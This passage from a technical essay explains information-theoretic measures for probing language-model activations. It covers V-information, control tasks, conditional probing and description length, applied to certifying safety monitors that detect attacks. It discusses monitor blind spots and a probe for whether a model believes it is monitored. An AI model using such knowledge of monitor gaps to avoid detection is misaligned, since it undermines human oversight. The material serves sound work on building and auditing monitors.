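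Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, report both kinds of score for language models that take speech as input. For four emotions in a speaker's voice, which have an entropy of 2 bits, linear probes extracted 1.49 to 1.75 bits where the signal was strong. For whether a sentence was a question or a statement, the model's own output weights separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, but linear probes extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of 1. Peng and Nuchged conclude that the signal is weaker than the AUROC implies, but the two results are compatible, because an AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to about 0.25 bits if the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. Sample size may also have played a part, since this task had only 430 recordings and each of the main emotion datasets had more than 4,000.

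### Single cases

V-information is an average over cases, and an auditor may want to know about one of them. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the pointwise V-information of a case as

$$\mathrm{PVI}(r \to y) = \log_2 g'[r](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y),$$

where *g*′ is the best reader in V with the activations, *g* is the best reader without them, and *y* is the correct label. To estimate it, one trains both readers on the same examples, with the input removed for *g*, and compares the probabilities they give to the correct label of a held-out case. The average over all held-out cases is the estimate of V-information.

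Suppose 1% of requests are attacks, so that *g* always gives "attack" a probability of 0.01. If *g*′ gives an actual attack a probability of 0.5, the activations have contributed log₂(0.5/0.01) = 5.6 bits. If *g*′ gives a harmless request a probability of 0.5 of being harmless, the contribution is log₂(0.5/0.99), or about −1 bit. Pointwise values can be negative even though the average over the whole distribution can't. A reader that gives a harmless request a probability of 0.8 of being harmless classifies it correctly, but the value is still negative because 0.8 is lower than the base rate of 0.99.

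Examples with strongly negative values are worth rechecking because their labels may be wrong. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the sentences with the lowest values were mislabelled. "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical, had one of the lowest values, at −3.5 bits. For a safety monitor, the lowest-valued examples would include the attacks it rated least suspicious, along with any mislabelled examples.

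Pointwise V-information can't serve as an alarm, because computing it requires the correct label. It also depends on the distribution a case is drawn from, so the same prompt can have one value among coding questions and another among general conversation. Averages over subsets, such as all prompts in French, are useful for comparing those subsets, but they don't equal each subset's V-information, because the readers were optimal for the whole distribution.

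### Replacing bits with a utility

Operators usually care about missed attacks and false alarms, not logarithms of probabilities. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define a generalised V-information for such purposes. A reader *d* may output any kind of response, such as a decision to block a request, and a utility function *u*(*y*, *c*) states how good response *c* is when the correct label is *y*. If the reader already has *X* and also receives *Z*, then

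$$I_V^u(Z \to Y \mid X) = \sup_{d \in V}\mathbb{E}\big[u(Y, d[X,Z])\big] - \sup_{d \in V}\mathbb{E}\big[u(Y, d[X])\big].$$

This is the gain in the best achievable utility from adding *Z* to a baseline *X*. For a monitor that has only the activations, *Z* is the activations and *X* is empty. If the response is a set of probabilities and the utility is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the formula gives ordinary conditional V-information.

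The choice of utility can change whether a probe is useful. The probe in the earlier example catches 8 of 10 attacks among 1,000 requests and wrongly flags 99 harmless ones. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a missed attack as 20. An operator without the activations does best to flag nothing, for a loss of 10 × 20 = 200. Using the probe reduces the loss to 2 × 20 + 99 = 139, so the activations are worth at least 61 units. If both errors count equally, flagging nothing gives a loss of 10 and using the probe gives 101. This probe is then worse than flagging nothing, though another reader in its family might still help.

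Even in the product example, where linear readers got 0 bits under log loss, the result changes if the utility is accuracy. A linear rule that answers +1 only when *a* and *b* are both +1 is right in three of the four cases, so the activations raise the best linear accuracy from 50% to 75%. The rule doesn't help under log loss because a linear reader can't be confident in those three cases without being confidently wrong in the fourth. Whether linear readers can extract anything therefore depends on the utility, so a certificate has to include both the utility and the family of readers.

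### Choosing the family for a certificate

For a detection claim, V should be the family of probes that the deployed monitor belongs to. That family is defined by how the monitor combines many tokens into one score, as well as by whether the probe is linear. The simplest probes that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini average over all tokens, so a 20-token attack in a 10,000-token prompt makes up only 0.2% of the average. Their MultiMax probe instead passes each token's activations through a small neural network, scores the result along several learned directions, and keeps the highest score in each direction. Averaging and MultiMax probes form different families, and a prompt's activations may hold much more usable information for one than for the other.

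A certificate for one family of readers may not hold for another. Xu and colleagues trained neural networks to produce features from which one family of classifiers could not recover a sensitive attribute, such as a person's race or gender. On three datasets, the training mostly worked against that family, but other families extracted more. Comparisons between layers also depend on the family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two sets of activations can differ under a rigid family of readers but be equivalent under a more expressive one. The activations before and after the layer that multiplies *a* and *b* are an example.

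Even for the right family, V-information describes the best reader, which may not be the deployed one. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the internal states of two systems each carry 1 bit of V-information about a yes-or-no question. One system always answers correctly, but the other is wrong half the time because its decision rule doesn't extract the answer. A certificate should therefore report the deployed monitor's cross-entropy alongside the estimate for its family. If the monitor performs well below that estimate, better training may help. If the family's V-information is low, the operator needs a different family or a different layer.

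To find out what the model could extract from the same activations, V should match the operations that its later layers can perform. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have exactly the form of the component in question. They applied this to attention heads, which use two learned matrices to determine how strongly each word draws on the others. Their probe had the same form, but they trained its matrices from scratch to predict the grammatical structure of a sentence.

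An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical structure. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, or 90%, and 25.5 bits from a related model, RoBERTa. A more restricted probe, whose two matrices had to be equal, extracted only 23 bits, so it would have understated what an attention head could extract. The full probe extracted far less from an untrained network than from the trained ones.

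These figures are upper limits on what a head uses, because the probe's matrices could change while the model's are fixed. None of BERT's heads produced weights that closely resembled the grammatical structure, although several heads might each use part of it.

The two choices of V give two numbers for the same activations and labels, and their difference is a measure of the monitor's blind spot:

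$$\text{blind spot} = I_{V_{\text{model}}}(R \to Y) - I_{V_{\text{monitor}}}(R \to Y).$$

In the product example, a linear monitor placed before the multiplying layer can extract 0 bits, while that layer can extract 1 bit. The blind spot is the difference, 1 bit that the model can use and the monitor can't. Moving the monitor one layer later or adding products to its family would remove the blind spot. A negative difference would mean that the monitor can extract information that the later layers can't.

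Even when the difference is zero, the two families might each extract half a bit, but about different cases, and the monitor would then miss information available to the model. Comparing pointwise values case by case can reveal this. The difference also depends on how much of the model the first family includes. If that family includes all the remaining layers with freely adjustable weights, its V-information may come close to mutual information, which is the same for almost any network, and estimating it would take an enormous amount of data. Matching one component at a time, as Pimentel and colleagues did, keeps the number meaningful.

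### Is the choice of V arbitrary?

A critic can object that V-information replaces one clear quantity with a separate quantity for each family, so a researcher can choose V to get the desired answer. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a choice of V is a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, made for reasons outside the theory. That hypothesis can be wrong. For example, researchers first proposed that distances between activations encode a sentence's grammatical structure after a linear transformation, and later work argued that other geometries fit better.

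This reply is adequate when something outside the theory determines the family, as with an operator's monitor or an attention head. The objection is stronger when someone wants to know what the activations make available without reference to any particular reader. Lee and Kondor's symmetry argument, which leaves only the polynomials up to some fixed degree, addresses that case.

They imagine two models that give identical outputs for every input. Each computes its output scores by multiplying its final activations by a matrix, *Λh* in the first model and *Λ*\**h*\* in the second. If *Λ*\**h*\* = *Λh* for every input, then under mild conditions the two sets of activations differ only by an invertible linear map. If the output scores include an added constant, the activations may also differ by a shift. They therefore require a family's results to stay the same when the coordinates change.

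They tested what happens when a family lacks this stability. A probe that could use all squares and products gave the same scores, to within rounding error, after they changed the coordinates and adjusted its weights to match. A second probe, limited to the 50 terms that had been most useful in the original coordinates, had an *R*² of −18.3 after the change, far worse than always predicting the average, although the activations carried the same information as before.

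The argument does not determine the degree. The exact symmetry also holds only for the final layer, while most monitors use activations from the middle of a model. Lee and Kondor suggest that other symmetries may apply in the middle layers and may permit richer families.

The sampling bound for linear readers also creates a conflict, because it depends on a limit on the size of the weights, and changing the coordinates can change which probes that limit allows. If every activation is divided by ten, a probe needs weights ten times as large to give the same scores, and those weights may exceed the limit. Rescaling and rotating the activations beforehand, so that every direction has the same variance, removes this dependence. A certificate that relies on a weight limit should therefore state how the developers scaled the activations.

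## Ruling out what the probe learned by itself: control tasks and baselines

Suppose a probe correctly identifies the part of speech of 97% of the words in held-out sentences. The network may have computed each word's grammatical role, or its activations may only make each word easy to identify, and the probe learned from its labelled examples that "dog" is a noun and "the" a determiner. Testing on held-out sentences can't distinguish these explanations, because most of the words in them also occur in the training sentences.

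Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how well a given probe can learn such a word list.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang's main example uses a corpus of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. To build the control task, they draw a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to how common the tags are in the real data. Every occurrence of the word gets that tag, so if "run" is assigned the adverb tag, it is labeled an adverb in both "they run" and "a long run". They then train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and test it on held-out sentences.

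The control task's random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the network can't have learned them. Beyond chance, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag during training. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus whatever it guesses correctly on the rest. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

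A word must keep the same tag wherever it occurs. If every occurrence got a new random tag, as with the random signs in Rademacher complexity, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and the task could not show which probes can learn the tags by themselves.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
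|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its advantage on real tags may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise, though the linear probe also memorises a good deal.

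The control task measures a probe's capacity to memorise. A selectivity of 4.5 means that the probe could have reached most of its accuracy with a word list, but it may still have relied on grammatical information in the activations. Selectivity therefore doesn't measure how much of the score comes from the activations.

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting probes. Limiting the hidden layer to 10 units, or limiting the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also helped at the right setting. Training on fewer sentences worked for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not reliably help. Stopping training early made little difference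 to part-of-speech probes.

The most selective probe isn't always the best one. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0%. The network's selectivity was −0.7, so it learned random attachments slightly better than real ones. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless conclude that the bilinear probe can't extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher may reasonably prefer the network.

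### The dispute over memorising

Pimentel and colleagues, who want probes to extract as much as possible, call the choice between "the activations encode it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. They also object that control tasks lack the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it a single tag. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data, and the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to want that, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

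The two sides disagree about what a probe's mistakes mean. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger network often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." They suspect that it combined separate signs of "name" and "plural" into a distinction that ELMo doesn't make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the network made fewer errors overall, so researchers who use it are less likely to misjudge what the activations contain.

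As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues keep the real labels and simplify the activations. Their control function *c* turns a word's activations into something with less information, such as the word's context-free fastText vector. The gain is the information that this step loses:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)).$$

For English parts of speech, the probes left 0.39 bits of uncertainty with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, an estimated gain of 0.16 bits. For the type of grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, the gain was 0.55 bits, or 12% of the label's entropy, the largest among the eleven languages. Context-free word vectors therefore account for most of what these probes can extract from BERT. But Pimentel and colleagues concede that with perfect probes, the gain would measure only a fact about English rather than BERT, namely how much a sentence reveals about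 a word's label beyond what the word itself reveals.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by rearranging the equation on which Pimentel and colleagues rely:

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the activations hold a lot of information about the label, or because the probe's own error, the KL term, is small. Suppose the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and probes on two layers both have a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits. One layer might hold 0.6 bits of information about the label and have a probe with no error, while the other holds 1 bit and has a probe with an error of 0.4 bits.

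This is a good reason not to rank layers by cross-entropy alone, but Pimentel and colleagues are still right that a probe can't add information that the activations lack. That leaves only part of Hewitt and Liang's worry, that the information may be just the word's identity, which almost any network preserves.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that the two criteria nearly coincide. They measure both in cross-entropy, as the loss on the control minus the loss on the real task, and assume perfect randomisation. Each difference then equals

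$$I(Y;R) - \big(\mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}\big) + \text{constant},$$

so both are accurate to the extent that the probe's errors on the real task and on the control cancel out. The derivation treats random labels as independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because the activations determine the word and the word determines its tag, but this changes only the constant.

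The experimental evidence that the two criteria agree is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on a multilingual BERT, using more than 10,000 different settings, and ranked them by selectivity in accuracy and by gain in cross-entropy. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They call this high agreement because it is comparable to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. That comparison mainly shows that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy also changes the ranking substantially. None of the correlations compares the two criteria when both are measured in cross-entropy, which is the case their derivation covers. A team that selects a probe by one criterion should not expect the other to favour the same probe.

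In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raise the separate problem that the random labels may be easier to extract from some activations than from others. They gave each distinct word a random tag and trained three kinds of probe on GPT-2, first with its trained weights and then with random ones.

| Probe | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 (%) |
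|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| Neural network | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Tuned prompt | 74.5 | 7.7 |

If control accuracy depended only on the probe, the two columns would match. The drop shows that training made words easier to recognise from GPT-2's activations, so selectivity subtracts some accuracy that comes from the model. The effect is largest for the tuned prompt, a trained sequence of vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 outputs the label. Selectivity ranks this method as the worst of the three, but comparison with a random network ranks it as the best. On real parts of speech, it reaches 94.3% with the trained GPT-2 and 13.1% with the random one, which is barely above the accuracy of always naming the most common tag. The tuned prompt is an unusual probe because its vectors change the activations that follow, but the linear probe shows the same dependence on a smaller scale.

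### Conditional probing

Training a probe on random labels measures how much it could memorise. A different test measures what the activations contribute beyond a chosen baseline, such as the identity of the word. Hewitt and colleagues point out that training separate probes on the activations and the baseline, then subtracting their scores, gives the wrong value for this contribution when the two contain different information about the label.

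Suppose half of all prompts contain a keyword that settles whether they are attacks, and attacks and harmless prompts are equally common in both halves. When there is a keyword, let the baseline *b* be +1 for attacks and −1 for harmless prompts, and let the activation *a* be 0. When there is no keyword, let *a* be +1 or −1 in the same way, and let *b* be 0. A linear probe on either number alone gets the label right when that number isn't 0 and has to guess otherwise, so each gives 0.5 bits out of 1. Subtracting the baseline's result from the activation's gives 0, which would suggest that the activation adds nothing, but a probe with both numbers can add them and always get the label right.

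Conditional probing therefore gives the baseline to both probes. One takes the baseline joined to the activations, [*B*; *R*], and the other takes the baseline joined to a row of zeros, [*B*; 0], which keeps the inputs the same length. With cross-entropy as the score, the difference estimates conditional V-information:

$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, R).$$

In the example this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. In theory the result is never smaller than what plain subtraction gives, because a probe with both inputs can ignore the baseline. When estimated from limited data, it can be smaller.

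The distinction disappears for mutual information, which assumes unlimited computing power. A control function computes its output from the activations, so supplying that output as well adds no information. But a word's identity may be hard for a linear probe to extract from a deep layer, so supplying it separately can help a great deal.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to compare the twelve layers of RoBERTa, with the context-free word vectors that enter the first layer as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors fades, while the information the network adds from context remains usable in much later layers. It also shrank the differences between layers for grammatical relations and narrowed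 the gap between ELMo's two layers, but the results for names and sentiment did not change. Conditional probing addresses Hewitt and Liang's concern more directly than random labels do, because word identity can no longer inflate a layer's score.

### Controls for safety probes

A control task has to test for the shortcut that the developers are worried about. Giving every word a random tag is a sensible control when the probe is likely to memorize a label for each word. A safety probe usually labels a whole prompt or a moment in a conversation, so its likely shortcuts are different.

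| Possible shortcut | Control | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary of the prompt | A classifier that receives only the text | It scores about as well as the probe |
| Phrasing typical of attacks | Harmless prompts with the same phrasing | The probe flags them |
| Position in the text | Real labels shuffled among tokens at the same position | The control probe scores about as well |
| A marker in the prompt | Removing the marker, and separately a random span of equal length | Only removing the marker lowers the score |

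Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined the first two shortcuts in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes separated malicious prompts from ordinary instructions and questions with over 98% accuracy. Naive Bayes, a simple method that here counted words and short word sequences, scored 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. The researchers then had a language model replace only the harmful content of malicious prompts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the language model also paraphrased the prompts, the probes flagged at most about 17%, so the phrasing had caused most of the false alarms.

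Part of the problem was that the harmless training examples came from general-purpose datasets and rarely resembled attacks, so a probe could separate the classes by phrasing alone. Google DeepMind adds hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble attacks, to its training data for this reason. Wang and colleagues' experiments show what probes learned from easy data, but not what a probe could learn from the same activations with better examples.

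In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used prompts that make keywords less useful. In the XSTest dataset, for example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. The best text-only classifier, a logistic regression on short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728, and linear probes on four models reached 0.878 to 0.931. When Tsatsos tested the same classifiers on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, the text-only classifier fell to 0.640 and the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. The probes' advantage there ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos recommends reporting a text-only baseline beside every probe, on the same test and on at least one dataset not used in training.

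A probe looks better when it is compared with a weak text classifier. If Tsatsos had counted only single words, the baseline on XSTest would have been 0.679. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. It compares them with baselines that use word counts, word sequences and sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model trained to represent the meaning of a text. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the word-sequence and embedding baselines. The probes' advantage therefore does not depend on a weak baseline.

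Activations can add a lot when the label concerns a model's behaviour, which a text classifier would have to predict from the text alone. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests probes that use a safety classifier's internal state to detect its mistakes. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. A control trained the same way on only the text caught 7% to 56%, and trailed the probe by at least 21 percentage points in every combination.

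The baseline should also receive all the text that existed when the model produced the activations. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene were only slightly better than a text classifier before the model wrote out its reasoning, and much better afterwards. But the classifier received only the prompt. The written reasoning may state the decision outright, so a fair test of the later probes would also give the baseline that reasoning.

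### Position and markers

Tokens at the start of a text differ systematically from later ones, and their labels may differ too. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied activations from chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They copied the activations at each token into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activations "recovering" if the answer was correct. Activations from earlier in the chain recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well just by estimating a token's position.

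They trained two control probes. For the "origin" control, they gave all activations at a given position in the chain the same random label, keeping the overall share of positive labels unchanged. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the position and memorising its label, much as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. For the "within-position" control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The 50th token, for example, keeps its true success rate, but the questions labelled as successes there are random. The best a probe can do is predict each position's success rate, which is the shortcut they were worried about.

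| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Predicting from position alone is little better than guessing, so position can't explain the probes' scores. The averages obscure one failure on questions about causal judgement, where Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

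A single marker in the prompt can account for all of a probe's apparent accuracy. In a 2026 audit, a probe for whether a model believed it was being monitored had an AUROC of 1.00. The auditor then removed one tag that let the model infer whether it was being observed, and the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance. Removing a random span of the same length barely changed the score. The auditor concluded that the probe had detected the tag rather than a belief.

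The removal test rules out the rest of the prompt as the source of the score, but it can't by itself show whether the probe detects the tag or the belief. If the tag was the model's only evidence that it was being monitored, removing it would also remove the belief, and even a perfect probe for the belief would fall to 0.50. A better test would convey the same fact in different words, and also put the tag in contexts where it has no bearing on monitoring. A probe for the belief should respond to the fact however it is worded, but not to the tag in those unrelated contexts.

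In the same audit, a probe for whether a model would refuse a request passed this kind of check. On harmful and harmless prompts that shared the same trigger words, its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.59 for a baseline of simple text statistics.

### Measuring what activations add to a text monitor

An operator considering a probe can usually monitor the text already, so the useful number is how much the activations improve on that monitor. Tsatsos and Wang and colleagues compare two separate scores, which is the plain subtraction that Hewitt and colleagues warn about. An advantage of 0.03 in AUROC could mean that the probe catches the same attacks as the text classifier, or quite different ones.

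Conditional probing can tell these apart, with the text monitor's score as the baseline *B*. The developers first score every prompt with a version of the text monitor that did not have that prompt in its training data, since scores on training data would look too good. They then train one probe on the score and the activations, and another on the score and zeros, and compare cross-entropies on held-out prompts. Suppose the label has an entropy of 1 bit and the results are as follows:

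| Input | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Text monitor's score and zeros | 0.60 bits |
| Activations alone | 0.55 bits |
| Text monitor's score and activations | 0.30 bits |

Plain subtraction would give the activations' contribution as 0.05 bits, but they add 0.30 bits to what the text monitor provides. If the last figure had been 0.55, the probe would have made the text monitor redundant, the two together would have caught nothing new, and the operator could keep the cheaper one.

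The result holds only for the text monitor that the developers used. Because the text determines the activations, the activations would add nothing to a text monitor with unlimited computing power. They add a great deal to a keyword filter and may add much less to a large language model that reads the whole conversation. The certificate should therefore specify the text monitor, the text it received and how the developers trained it.

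## Counting the effort of extraction: minimum description length

Control tasks and conditional probing compare probes after training, so they don't measure how much effort the training took. To reach the same loss, a probe may need a hundred labelled examples on one layer and ten thousand on another. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a probe's quality and the effort needed to achieve it in one measure, the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

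### Sending the labels

Alice has the activations and the label for each of *n* examples, and Bob has only the activations. If a label has *K* possible values and they use no probe, Alice needs log₂ *K* bits to send Bob each label, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If they both have the same trained probe, she can use short codewords for labels the probe gives a high probability. A label with probability *q* then takes −log₂ *q* bits, so the total is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the examples.

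Bob can't train that probe himself, because he doesn't have the labels. Alice therefore has to convey the probe as well as the labels, and the description length counts both, which removes the reward for memorising. A large network can fit random labels perfectly, but Alice gains nothing if conveying the network takes as many bits as sending the labels directly. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, show that labels drawn uniformly at random are almost impossible to compress. The chance of saving more than 11 bits is below one in a thousand, however many labels there are.

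The obvious way to convey a probe is to send its weights. At 32 bits each, a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant would cost 131,104 bits, which is 131 times the cost of sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels without it. The *variational code* reduces this cost by sending each weight only as precisely as the labels require. Before Alice looks at the labels, she and Bob agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights θ. She then looks for a second distribution, β, that minimises

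$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid r_i)\Big].$$

The KL term is the code length of the weights. It is zero if β equals the prior, and it usually grows as Alice specifies the weights more exactly. A weight whose exact value makes little difference can keep a wide distribution, so it adds little to the code length. The other term is the average code length of the labels when the weights are drawn from β.

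With the *online code*, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on a probe design, a training procedure and a random seed, and divide the examples into blocks that end at positions *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*ₛ = *n*. Alice sends the first block without a probe. They each train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to send the next one. Before every further block, they retrain on all the labels sent so far. The total is

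$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_i \mid r_i),$$

where θ with subscript *j* stands for the weights after training on the first *t*ⱼ examples. The code is short if the probe starts to predict well early on.

### A worked online code

Suppose Alice has 1,000 yes-or-no labels and sends them in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. Probe A and Probe B have the same design but take their activations from different layers.

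| Block | Labels used in training | Probe A, bits per label | Probe A, cost | Probe B, bits per label | Probe B, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 140 |
| Last 600 | 400 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| Total | | | 240 | | 390 |

After training on 400 labels, the probes are equally good, so comparing their loss at that point would not distinguish them. The 150-bit difference comes entirely from the second and third blocks, when Probe B was still learning. To compare datasets of different sizes, researchers can divide the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe by the description length, as *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) does. The resulting compression score is 4.2 for Probe A and 2.6 for Probe B.

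The totals also include errors that remain after the probe has finished learning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, remove these by subtracting what the finished probe would pay for the same number of new labels:

$$\text{excess} = L_{\text{online}} - n \times (\text{final test loss}).$$

If each trained probe needs 0.1 bits to encode a new label, the excess is 140 bits for Probe A and 290 for Probe B. Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for fine-tuning, to help distinguish bringing out an ability that a language model already has from teaching it a new one. For random labels the excess is about zero, because the labels take 1 bit each to encode both during training and afterwards. A low excess therefore indicates easy extraction only if the final loss is also low.

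### The result at ELMo's input layer

Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and on its control task, in which every word has one random tag. At ELMo's input layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units had these results:

| | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Variational code | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
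| Online code | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |

The probe is more accurate on the random tags, presumably because they never depend on the rest of the sentence, which the input layer has no information about. But the real tags have a shorter description length. With the variational code, Alice needs 0.17 bits per word to send the real tags and 0.28 to send the random ones. Words with similar vectors often have the same real tag, so a fairly simple rule covers many of them, but random tags require something closer to a word list. The sizes of the probes fit this explanation. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights of zero, so training removed units that added more bits to the code than they saved. It left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, and 214 and 137 for random tags.

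They repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The variational code for real tags stayed between 159 and 163 kilobits, while the code for random tags ranged from 254 to 336, so the size of the gap depended on the probe design even though the order of the two tasks did not.

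Description lengths should also be compared with those from an untrained network. For labeling the phrases of a sentence, the variational code took 1,181 kilobits at the input layer, 877 at a higher layer with random weights, and 603 at the same layer of the trained network. The random layer therefore achieved about half of the trained layer's saving over the input layer. With the online code, the lengths were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kilobits, and the random layer achieved only 12% of the saving. Both codes rank the three layers in the same order but give different estimates of how much training contributed, so a certificate that reports a description length should name the code.

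### Information after a given number of examples

V-information depends on the best reader in a family, however many examples it takes to find that reader. Suppose the labels in the worked code are evenly split and the best reader in the family averages 0.1 bits per label on either layer. V-information is then 0.9 bits for both layers and doesn't reflect the difference in effort. With enough data, description length per label stops reflecting it too. Over the first 1,000 labels, the description length averages 0.24 bits per label for Probe A and 0.39 for Probe B, but both averages approach 0.1 as more labels are added.

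The Bayesian mutual information of Pimentel and Cotterell does depend on the number of examples. For an agent that starts with a prior over possible relations between activations and labels, and updates it on a dataset *d*ₙ of *N* labelled examples, it is

$$I_\theta(R \to Y \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y \mid R, d_N).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of the agent's predictions on new examples without the activations, and the second is the cross-entropy with them. The quantity starts at zero for an agent that knows nothing about the task beforehand. As *N* grows, it converges, under some technical conditions, to V-information for the family of relations that the agent's prior allows. If that family includes the true relation, the limit is Shannon's mutual information.

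If guessing costs 1 bit per label, the worked code gives these values:

| Labelled examples | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 100 | 0.6 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 200 | 0.8 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 400 | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |

Multiplying each value by the size of the block that follows and adding the results gives a saving of 760 bits for Probe A and 610 for Probe B, compared with sending all 1,000 labels without a probe. The description length reduces the whole learning curve to a single number. The curve itself is more useful to a developer who has 200 labelled examples and wants to know how well a probe trained on them would perform.

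Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments show why the number of examples matters. They compared fastText's word vectors with random vectors, one for each word. Both kinds identify the word, so they hold the same Shannon information about its part of speech. With little data, the probes extracted much less from the random vectors, but in English the difference nearly disappeared as the number of examples grew.

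### When effort matters for a monitor

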